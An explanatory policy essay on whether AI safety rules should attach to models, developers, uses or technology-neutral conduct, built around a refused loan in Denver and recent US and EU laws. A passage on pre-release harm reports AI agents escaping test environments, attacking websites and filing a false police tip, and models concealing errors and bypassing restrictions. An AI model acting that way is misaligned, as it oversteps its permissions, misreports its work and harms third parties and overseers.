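# Should Safety Rules Attach to AI Models or to the Decisions They Inform?

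## What a safety rule can attach to

Governments that want to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer must choose what to regulate. A rule can apply to the model, which is the trained mathematical core of a product such as ChatGPT, to the company that builds it, or to a particular use of it, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. Lawmakers can also regulate an act without mentioning AI, as laws against fraud and discrimination do. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Colorado had all passed AI laws, but they had not all made the same choice. That choice determines who must act, when they must act, and whether the rule will still fit after the technology changes.

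### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in Denver applies to her bank for a loan. The loan officer pastes her income, debts and job history into a general-purpose chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, and asks whether she looks like a good risk. The chatbot rates her a poor risk. The officer had been undecided, and now refuses the loan.

A model-level rule applies because a model has some property, so nothing that happens in this story affects whether it applies. Lawmakers usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. If the model behind the chatbot is above the legal threshold, its developer, the company that trained it, had duties long before the woman applied, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and writing up the results. If the model is below the threshold, the developer has no duties under the rule. The bank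 has none in either case.

A company-level rule applies based on a fact about the developer, such as its revenue or research spending. The duties, such as publishing a plan for managing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, again fall on the developer and have little to do with loans. But the coverage differs. The rule covers a rich developer even when it releases a small model that took little computation to train, but it doesn't cover a start-up with a very large model and hardly any revenue.

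A use-level rule, which applies because someone uses AI for a certain purpose or decision, applies to the bank as the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is one such law, and it covers lending among other fields. It applies when an automated tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to such things as credit, work, housing or health care. The bank must give notice beforehand that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. After the refusal, it has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language, including the part the tool played. The woman may then correct wrong data about herself and request a review by a person with the authority to overturn the refusal, though the bank must offer the review only as far as is "commercially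 reasonable".

The chatbot's developer owes much less under the same law. It must give the bank documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the tool for such decisions, and it shares liability for unlawful discrimination only if the bank used the tool in a way the developer intended or advertised. The statute may not cover a general chatbot at all, because it exempts conversational tools whose terms of use forbid this purpose. A small change of wording would release the bank too. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's new privacy regulations cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making. They would not cover the same refusal if a loan officer in Sacramento knew how to read the output, weighed it against the rest of the file and had the power to decide otherwise.

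The last possibility is a technology-neutral rule, which names an act, function or result but not the technical means. For example, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, and requires them to notify applicants they refuse and to give reasons, at least on request. It applies whether the loan officer consulted a chatbot, used a printed scorecard or relied on his own judgment. Colorado's legislators allowed for the overlap with their own law, so a bank whose federal notice also contains everything the state requires need not send a second one. The woman would not learn from the federal notice alone that a chatbot had any part in the decision.

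### From training to harm

These rules apply at different stages of a chain. In training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until they produce useful outputs. The result is a model. Somebody then adds software, tools, filters and a user interface to make an AI system. An organisation deploys the system by putting it to work. A person, or the system itself, then makes a decision based on an output, and that decision may cause harm, such as denying a loan to a creditworthy applicant. One company can control several stages. In the Denver case, the developer controls every stage up to and including the AI system, and the bank controls deployment and the decision. But a software firm could just as easily rent the model from the developer and sell banks a lending product built on it.

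The line between model and system has caused more trouble than the others because laws impose different duties on models and systems. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 for AI systems and similar terms but only 43 for models. Most of the official definitions descend from texts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and successive revisions of those texts blurred the line further. Under the OECD's 2019 scheme, an AI system consisted of sensors, a reasoning part and "actuators" that act on the world. A credit-scoring program has no actuator, so on a strict reading the complete system also included the bank staff who approve or refuse the loan, such as the Denver loan officer.

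Sun and colleagues propose narrower definitions, in which a model is a set of trained parameters plus their architecture, which specifies exactly how those parameters turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins them to any other parts. To classify a component, one checks whether it consists of trained parameters.

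| Component | What it is | Which side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra weights that later training attaches to a finished model | Model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the builder places before each conversation | System |
| Retrieval database | Documents from which the product fetches facts as it runs | System |
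| Input and output filters | Software that blocks certain requests or replies | Unclear |

Filters are hard to classify. Some are products of training, so they would pass the test for belonging to a model. But when Sun and colleagues discuss EU law, they count output filters as parts of the system. They agree with the preamble to the EU's AI Act on the main point, that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

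The distinction matters in practice because much of what makes a chatbot behave well or badly lies outside the model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the capacity to write sexual content came from that model. The court looked instead at how they had rewritten the system prompt, set the safety constraints and designed the interaction, and it held them responsible. A rule that covered only models would not have applied to those choices.

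Italy had the opposite problem. In 2023 its data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it saw no proper legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user rights. But the order applied to the service, and training had already worked the data into the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI never said publicly whether it had removed or isolated any of that data. Because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the service, the authority had at least directed its order at the right company. If a second company had run the service, it could have complied only by shutting the service down or changing models.

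Developers do not keep to the distinction between model and system either. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, as their products came to include filters and prompts as well as weights. The distinction is useful to lawmakers when different companies control the model and the system, but it matters little when one company controls both.

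### Three questions in one

Disputes over whether to regulate "the technology" or "its use" usually mix three questions. The first is which link in the chain from model to decision a rule attaches to. The second is whether the rule names a technology. The third is whether either of those questions is being asked about the rule's trigger, which is the condition that brings someone under it, or about the duty it then imposes. Answering one question settles very little about the others.

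A rule on uses can be technology-specific, although many people believe it must be technology-neutral. Colorado's law attaches to decisions, which is about as far from the model as a rule can get while still concerning AI, yet it applies only when a computational tool has influenced the decision. Had the officer refused the same woman on a hunch, the law would not have applied. Dean Ball's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, pressed this point by separating rules on models, rules on uses and rules on conduct, his name for technology-neutral rules. His example was the EU's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban does not stop a teacher from reading a pupil's face. OpenAI had just shown its GPT-4o model guessing a researcher's mood through a phone camera, and Ball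 wondered whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools. One can defend the ban on the ground that software, unlike a teacher, can watch every face in a building all day, but anyone who does so accepts Ball's distinction, because they are justifying different treatment for the technology.

Rules that attach to models can also be neutral about technology, and neutrality comes in degrees. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest model-level duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks and be used in many products) with "high-impact capabilities", a test that favours no method of building a model. The Act then presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a test tied to one way of making models powerful. A company-level rule could be more neutral still if it covered every firm with research spending above a certain sum,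 because it would name no technology.

The same part of the EU Act pairs a very technical trigger with an open-ended duty. A count of computing operations determines which developers it covers, and those developers must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The code of practice that fills in the details lists filters and staged access among the suitable means, so a developer can meet a model-level duty partly through the system around the model. Conversely, a statute could pair a neutral trigger with a highly specific duty, for example by covering every lender, with or without a chatbot, and requiring each to run its loan refusals through one prescribed statistical test.

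A rule's trigger should be considered separately from the duty it imposes, because many objections are valid against only one of them. Training compute, for example, is an easily measured proxy for the risk lawmakers care about. If it is a bad proxy, the trigger is flawed, but the duty may still be worth imposing on somebody. How much harm a bad trigger does also depends on the duty. Wrongly making a company wait for a licence is a much larger error than wrongly making it publish a document.

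### Where technology neutrality comes from

The idea is older in telecommunications than in AI. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, trace it to a 2002 EU directive on electronic communications. (Their paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project.) The directive essentially defined a communications network as any system that conveys signals by electromagnetic means, "irrespective of the type of information conveyed". This definition covered copper, fibre and radio, as well as technologies that arrived later.

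People who call a law technology-neutral may mean any of three things: that it will treat technologies alike if they do the same job, that it will last, since parliaments can't rewrite statutes every six months, or that it will let customers choose which technologies win. In practice, all three lead to similar drafting advice, which is to define things by function, prescribe results, keep the text general, and let a regulator supply the detail. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that this advice has drawbacks: firms can game a vague rule more easily than a precise one, and small firms may struggle to work out what it requires of them. They also accept that a technology-specific criterion can be justified where it is a reasonable proxy for risk, and that a law about AI by its nature singles out a technology.

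The same directive also shows that a rule can name no technology and still depend on how an industry is arranged. It defined a communications *service*, in terms that looked equally neutral, as one consisting "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". The drafters had assumed that whoever sells a call also carries the signal. Skype let people talk as they did by telephone, but its calls fell outside the definition because its software ran on networks that other companies operated. Telephone companies had obligations that their new competitors did not, and they complained until a new code, adopted in 2018, removed the distinction. Meyers and colleagues see the same risk in the AI Act, which assumes an orderly line from model developer to system builder to deployer.

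The wish for durable law stems from a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it and change is hard. A technology-neutral rule offers a partial way out because it addresses a harm that people already understand and applies to new technologies as they arrive. A ban on refusing credit because of race, for example, can cover decisions made with chatbots even if it was written before they existed. This approach works less well for harms that nobody has yet identified, or that are too grave to deal with afterwards.

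Any rule will also be over-inclusive, covering some things that do not pose the danger, and under-inclusive, leaving out some that do. Read literally, a law on computation that assists decisions would cover pocket calculators, so the Colorado General Assembly exempted calculators and spell-checking by name. A compute threshold can be under-inclusive because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. This brings the small model close to the large model's abilities with far less computation, which can keep it below the threshold. Broad, neutral wording tends to make a rule over-inclusive, and narrow, specific wording tends to make it under-inclusive. But a provision that names a technology can also widen a law, as the EU's rules on general-purpose models did when legislators added them to a draft designed around particular uses.

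### The laws in December 2026

- The EU's AI Act has one layer for developers of general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, and another for AI systems in listed "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, whose start legislators have put off to December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).
- California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and puts its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that New York has since copied, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* records.
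- New York's RAISE Act will oblige frontier developers from 1 January 2027 to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on the large ones, as Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, summarises it.
- Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on the same day and attaches to consequential decisions that automated tools influence, in place of an earlier state law on "high-risk" AI systems which, Zweifel-Keegan notes, Colorado never put into operation.

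## The case for rules on uses and decisions

People who want AI rules to apply at the point of use, as with the Denver bank, argue from four premises. First, harm depends on context. Second, the properties of a model that lawmakers can measure are poor proxies for harm. Third, the maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee or control everything people do with it. Fourth, the law should treat the same act the same way, whatever tool a person uses to commit it. These premises do not all support the same policy. Taken strictly, the fourth counts against Colorado's AI law as much as against a rule on models, and some people who hold it want no AI law at all.

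### Harm depends on context

The usual version of the claim about context comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs harmful software. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the email itself is ordinary text about, say, an urgent deadline and a document to open. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. To be certain that a model would never write a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

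Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned the same way about biological weapons. A would-be bioterrorist can find facts about pathogens on the internet, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the cells without killing them or catching the disease, and spreading the result. Most of the questions such a person would ask a chatbot are general questions about synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could use even a model that never states a falsehood, by having it summarise true news stories and adding the misleading frame himself. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

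In each case the model lacks the one fact that separates a good use from a bad one. They conclude that the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites, belong where attackers use a model's outputs. They still want red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what it can do, but as an early warning of what criminals will soon manage rather than as proof that the model is safe. They would have outsiders do the red teaming, because a developer that proved its model could run a hacking campaign would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

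Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that it makes sense to study the model itself when the worry is that people will rely on bad medical or legal advice. The Denver refusal is closer to that case than to phishing. Nobody at the bank meant any harm, and if the chatbot misjudges people with irregular work histories, it will probably misjudge them at every bank that uses it. Also, the party best placed to defend against misuse is not always the one a law should bind. Phishing is already a crime, so another rule on that use would add little. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences that email companies and browser makers provide, but the one new legal duty they propose, to monitor and report misuse, would fall on whoever hosts a model.

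The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment. The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow support him. They agree that developers should train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They had also listed sexual images of real people made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify consent. Even so, they thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, which takes away little of a model's usefulness. Blocking all emails, by comparison, would make a model nearly useless. Missing context therefore doesn't rule out a safeguard in the model, but it means the safeguard will also block some honest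 use, and how much depends on the category. Refusing to help make a virus more contagious may block little honest use, because few people have a good reason to ask and a developer could check the credentials of those who do.

Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their view twice since. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they pointed out that a phishing attack consists of many innocent-looking steps, and that the plan joining them exists only in the attacker's code. To give the model more context, a developer would have to let it access a great deal of personal data, which thieves would then try to steal. They also called regulators' emphasis on the use of AI over its development "appropriate", with exceptions such as transparency rules.

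Kapoor and Narayanan make a different argument in their latest statement, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which answers the writer Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's new dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously expensive and could be enforced only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck. Models with open weights, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by months, so restricting releases gains a few months at most unless governments also license models and control research. They would rather governments screen orders for synthetic biology, track dangerous materials and pay for security testing at hospitals, schools and power grids.

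This argument would hold even if one developer could make a perfectly safe model, since another would soon publish an unsafe one. But Kapoor and Narayanan now concede more than they did in the 2024 essay. They think AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They also admit that their preferred defences need many public bodies to work together, which the US federal government does badly. A delay of a few months is useful mainly if hospitals, for example, repair their systems in the meantime. The value of a model-level rule may therefore depend on how well governments do the downstream work that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

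### Broad rules with little in them

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful academic case for this approach. (One of the four, Solon Barocas, works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells products built on general-purpose models.) Before ChatGPT, most of the AI that concerned regulators did one task, such as scoring loan applicants or ranking job candidates. These products worked differently but raised the same worries about fairness, secrecy and accountability, so lawmakers could write one set of duties for all of them, such as notice, explanation and protection from discrimination.

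General-purpose models have no such common use. One model can help a bank judge a borrower, write a children's story, draft a contract and fix a computer program. The loan raises the old worry about discrimination. The story may be unsuitable for children or borrow too much from a living author, the contract may contain invented facts or reveal a client's secrets, and the program may have a security hole. A regulator who wants one rule for the model has to leave out whatever is specific to each use. What remains is mostly technical properties, such as the model's size or training compute, which are easy to measure but don't correspond to any of these worries. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules broad in scope but "shallow in substance".

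Supporters of rules on uses are right that one rule on a model cannot deal with every harm the model might do, but it may still deal with some. The EU's model-level duties on systemic risk, for example, are not meant to cover everyday uses such as writing children's stories. A model's uses need to have much less in common for a rule to address one or two grave dangers than for it to address every danger.

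Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can test a general-purpose model well enough for a regulator to rely on the result. Suppose a bank trains a scoring model on 40,000 of its 50,000 old loan records, then checks the model's predictions against what the other 10,000 borrowers did. The test has a clear target because everyone knows what the model is for, and the right scope because the model will only score loan applications. It is also reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same data and measure should get the same score.

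A general-purpose model offers none of these three advantages. It has no single task, so evaluators fall back on benchmarks, sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the link between those abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". No benchmark can cover all the uses people will find. A different prompt or a little further training can also change a model's behaviour so much that one evaluator's result poorly predicts another's. Wang and colleagues cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of legislation that ignored these problems. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, although they could not know who would use the model or with what safeguards.

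This criticism is weaker when an evaluator asks a narrow question, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack. If the model succeeds, that is worth knowing whoever ends up using it. Failure proves less, because better prompts or tools might have changed the result. A test before release can therefore reasonably be used to warn of dangers, the role Narayanan and Kapoor gave to red teaming, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a model is safe.

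Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Aim rules at applications and consequences.** Rules that name a technique invite people to switch techniques. The EU wrote its law on genetically modified crops around recombinant DNA, a method of splicing genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.
- **Use technical properties as triggers only as a last resort.** A technology-neutral rule must be demonstrably impractical, the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. Their candidates include a requirement that image generators block fake sexual images of real people.
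- **Look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm.** Regulators should find what now makes each step difficult, work out which existing laws depend on that difficulty, and ask whether AI removes it.

Biological weapons show how the last recommendation would work. An attacker has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence, turn the sequence into a living organism, and produce enough of it to spread. If AI makes the knowledge easier to get but leaves the materials scarce, laws that control laboratories and materials will still work, and governments can strengthen them. Leaving sensitive methods out of published papers would then be much less effective.

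The conditions in the second recommendation matter most for the choice between models and uses. Wang and colleagues accept that the danger of catastrophic misuse calls for technology-specific rules, because acting afterward may be too late. The best academic argument for regulating uses therefore does not extend to the harms that most worry supporters of model-level rules, including some that could arise before anyone uses the model.

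### What a maker can foresee and control

A company that builds a hiring tool knows that its customers will use it to rank applicants, and often designs it with those customers, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a defendant could have foreseen, which is one reason, as Wang and colleagues note, that telephone makers are not liable for crimes people plan by phone. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), made a similar comparison to web browsers and word processors. He argued that if the law held makers liable for every harmful use, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools.

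Sometimes even a maker who foresees a misuse cannot prevent it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has banned fake product reviews but is not pursuing the makers of the models that can write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* defends that choice by arguing that a model has no evident way to tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) extended the argument to agents, which are AI systems that act by using other software, arguing that a tester cannot find out before release what a model will do with a tool that does not yet exist. However, the commentary recommends continuous evaluation of the system in the real world rather than a rule for each use. This would keep the maker or operator under supervision for as long as the product is in service.

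A developer that cannot foresee every use may still foresee some of them very well. Wang and colleagues argue that developers at the top of the chain should not escape responsibility, because there are few of them, they decide what to release, and everyone further down depends on them. Their control after release depends on how they release the model. A developer that runs its model as an online service can read requests and close accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this monitoring to be much easier than teaching a model what to refuse, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one user together, while the model has to judge each request as it arrives. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up that control. The argument that developers lack control is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a chatbot like the one in Denver.

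### The same law for every tool

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, has argued for regulating uses as persistently as anyone in politics. It invests in AI start-ups, so it has money at stake. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025), the firm's head of AI policy, argued mainly from history. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still guilty. The protocols that carry internet traffic, web pages and email developed without regulatory duties, while the people and businesses who used them had to obey the law. When someone attacks another person with a hammer, the state prosecutes the attacker and doesn't create special rules for making hammers.

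Perault adds that a rule on models would not change whether a fraudster is guilty of fraud. But it would cost start-ups more than large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. He wants governments to spend money on enforcing existing laws, for example by giving prosecutors technical training.

The point about start-ups counts against only some triggers. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with very large revenues, which spares nearly every company Perault has in mind. His hammer comparison is also weaker than he suggests. Hammers need no special law partly because general product-liability law already covers defective ones. As Wang and colleagues point out, that law lets an injured person recover from anyone in the chain that made and sold the product. Treating AI like other tools would therefore not exempt its makers from liability.

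The firm's later statements are more qualified than the slogan. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for Congress to state explicitly that criminal, civil rights, consumer-protection and antitrust law apply to cases involving AI. The a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* presents the focus on harmful uses as the right policy until people better understand AI's marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks other technologies already pose. New evidence of danger could therefore, in principle, overturn the firm's position.

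The White House took a similar position in the legislative framework it sent to Congress in 2026. Mondaq's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that, under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child safety, against both developers and users.

### Whether existing law is enough

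*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, opposes all regulation of AI as such, whether the rules apply to models or to uses. Its first reason is that nobody can define AI. Colorado's 2024 law, since replaced, covered any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs" how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and AEI challenges readers to find a reading that excludes a light switch. The example is unfair because a light switch infers nothing, but AI is hard enough to define that Colorado's new law has to exempt calculators by name. AEI's second reason is that technologies change quickly and human interests do not. The law already forbids killing, whether with a hammer, a car or an AI system, and AEI wants it to forbid discrimination whatever the technology.

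Laws that never mention AI sometimes govern it well. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine and still controls how AI tools handle patients' data.

Dean Ball's "conduct-level" approach is close to AEI's but leaves more room for new law. Writing in Hyperdimensional, Ball accepted that legislators should update old laws where AI makes new crimes possible. He also thought it "basically fine" for the federal government to require reports on the very largest models, as a Biden-era executive order then did. Samuel Hammond, the policy analyst he was criticising, replied in the comments that Ball had answered a different question. Hammond agreed that rules on conduct would be better than the EU's rules on uses, but did not see this as a reason against using training compute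 to select a few laboratories for oversight. A year later Ball argued for such oversight himself, though with a different trigger. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to models or uses.

A broader objection is that old laws carry the assumptions of the industries legislators wrote them for. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare the United States to a software company that keeps patching bad code. They argue that Congress never dealt properly with the data brokers, cloud companies and app stores that AI now depends on, and that each new workaround makes the next one harder.

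The government's conduct in 2026 suggests that general law does not fully cover frontier models. The administration had wanted to leave AI to existing law, but the White House intervened in the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose abilities appeared to bear on national security. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that officials had no specific authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

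### A test: the duty to explain a refused loan

The refused loan in Denver is a fairer test of this view than Mythos, because a general law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already covers it. Under Regulation B, which details the lender's duty to give reasons, lenders have long had to tell an applicant more than that she failed to reach a qualifying score. In a 2022 circular on "credit decisions based on complex algorithms", the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The circular only interpreted the Act, so the duty would remain if the Bureau withdrew the circular. Colorado's legislators still relied on that duty when they wrote their 2026 law.

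With a traditional scorecard, a lender can comply easily. Suppose the bank requires 600 points and the woman has 570, having lost 40 for a short job history. The bank can tell her that her job history was the reason, and she can see what would have changed the answer. If the loan officer asks a chatbot to explain its rating, it may also mention her job history. But that explanation is also generated text, which may not describe what produced the poor rating, and the officer has no simple way to check. He can comply by rereading the file and reaching a judgment he can explain. If he relies on the rating alone, the bank may be breaking a law that already covers AI without any amendment by Congress.

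That is a success for technology neutrality, because the duty applies to a new tool without naming it and falls on the party that chose to use the tool. It may amount to a ban on unexplainable models in lending, though legislators never debated one. But the duty puts the whole burden on the bank, which did not train the model and may have no right to information from the developer. Each notice also concerns only one refusal. If a hundred banks rely on the same chatbot and it underrates the same kind of applicant, each bank may send out plausible reasons without any of them discovering the common cause.

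The duty works as well as it does because a refused loan has a known victim, a decision on a known date, and a lender that regulators can find and fine. Discrimination in hiring and housing has similar features. A biological attack planned with a chatbot's help has none of them until a notice would come too late to help.

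## The case for rules on models

Supporters of model-level rules start with dangers like that biological attack, where a duty on the user comes too late or the user will ignore it. They offer several arguments for placing duties on the developer. These arguments address different risks, and a lawmaker can accept one without accepting the others.

Few supporters of rules on models want to drop rules on uses. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early case for rules on models but agreed that intervening close to the harm deals with many of AI's problems. They compared AI to aviation, where the US government approves a new airplane before it flies, and separate rules govern who may fly it, how mechanics maintain it and how passengers behave. They wanted a similar early check on the few models that might help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or attack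 critical software, or that might escape human control.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

A use-level rule applies only after the developer has trained the model, tested it and perhaps used it inside the company, and harm can occur at each of those stages.

The best evidence for rules on models comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. OpenAI improved its test security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents got out again in September. In August, OpenAI and the British government's AI safety lab had published further cases on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that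 set out to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable".

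A rule like Colorado's would not have applied to these incidents, because no bank or employer was making a decision about anyone. Criminal hacking laws also fit badly, since they generally require a person who meant to break in. A website owner could still sue the developer for negligence, but only after the damage. To prevent the damage, a rule has to bind the developer before the test begins, when there is no customer or use to trigger it. The duty would mostly concern the system around the model, because in the cases where agents escaped, the fault was in the test environment. The incidents are good evidence that harm can occur before release, but the known damage was small, so they are weak evidence that such harm will be catastrophic.

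Training can also leave a model with tendencies its developer did not want. If graders reward whatever looks finished, a model that hides a mistake scores as well as one that made none, and training reinforces the habit. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which internal models concealed errors, invented information, used tools without permission or tried to bypass restrictions, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026). Such a habit is stored in the model's parameters, so it can appear in every product that uses the model. The bank in Denver would probably not notice it from one answer about one borrower, and could not remove it. But a model-level rule is only as effective against this risk as the developer's tests, and a model that conceals its errors is hard to test.

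Theft is a simpler case, because only the developer, or whoever stores the model's weights for it, can prevent it. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters, account checks and monitoring that the developer runs around the original. Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. How much a theft would matter depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of those anyone can download, a lead that Kapoor and Narayanan measure in months.

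Lastly, a developer can use a model in its own research before selling it to anyone. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with little or no human involvement. Outsiders might learn of this only if the law required the developer to tell them.

### Criminals and published weights

A rule on lending works because a bank that breaks it can lose its business. Someone who plans to release a pathogen has already decided to break the law against murder, so a further rule on using AI will not stop him. The law therefore has to apply to someone else who is in a position to prevent the harm and will obey it.

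Rules to prevent misuse could apply to AI developers, but they could also apply to companies that make DNA to order. Anderljung and Korinek, like Kapoor and Narayanan, support screening those orders. The argument supports rules on developers mainly where nobody further along can prevent misuse as well. That is more plausible for cyberattacks, where the defenders include every hospital and school with old software, than for biological weapons, where an attacker still needs scarce materials.

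The argument is stronger for models whose weights have been published, because the developer can no longer close a criminal's account and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which removing the safety filters from one of Meta's open models took less than $200 of technical resources. A rule on the developer of such a model therefore has to take effect before publication.

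This argument applies to many kinds of deliberate misuse, but only for models near the frontier, because withholding a model protects nobody if others at least as good are already available. It is also weaker across borders, since a developer abroad may publish an equivalent model within months.

### Uses nobody can list

Use-level laws usually list specific uses, such as hiring and credit. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI-security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, which might be used in health care one day and space exploration the next. He said that regulating it one application at a time would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole" (testimony published by openparliament.ca).

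The choice between rules on models and rules on uses depends on whether the danger changes from one use to the next. A biased loan refusal and an invented clause in a contract are different dangers, which supports rules on uses. The case for rules on models is stronger when a model has enough information about its situation to act against its operators' wishes, because it may then be dangerous in a bank, a laboratory or a power station.

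Harris drew the line in roughly the same place. For the more extreme risks, such as those from general-purpose models that are highly aware of their context, he thought lawmakers had to regulate the model because it was the source of the risk. For other risks he wanted rules on applications, and he considered the two approaches "deeply complementary". His argument therefore supports a model-level rule on loss of control but not the repeal of a rule on lending.

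### California's SB 1047

California nearly enacted a law based on these arguments in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. It would also have covered versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The cost conditions would have kept small companies outside the law even if computing became much cheaper.

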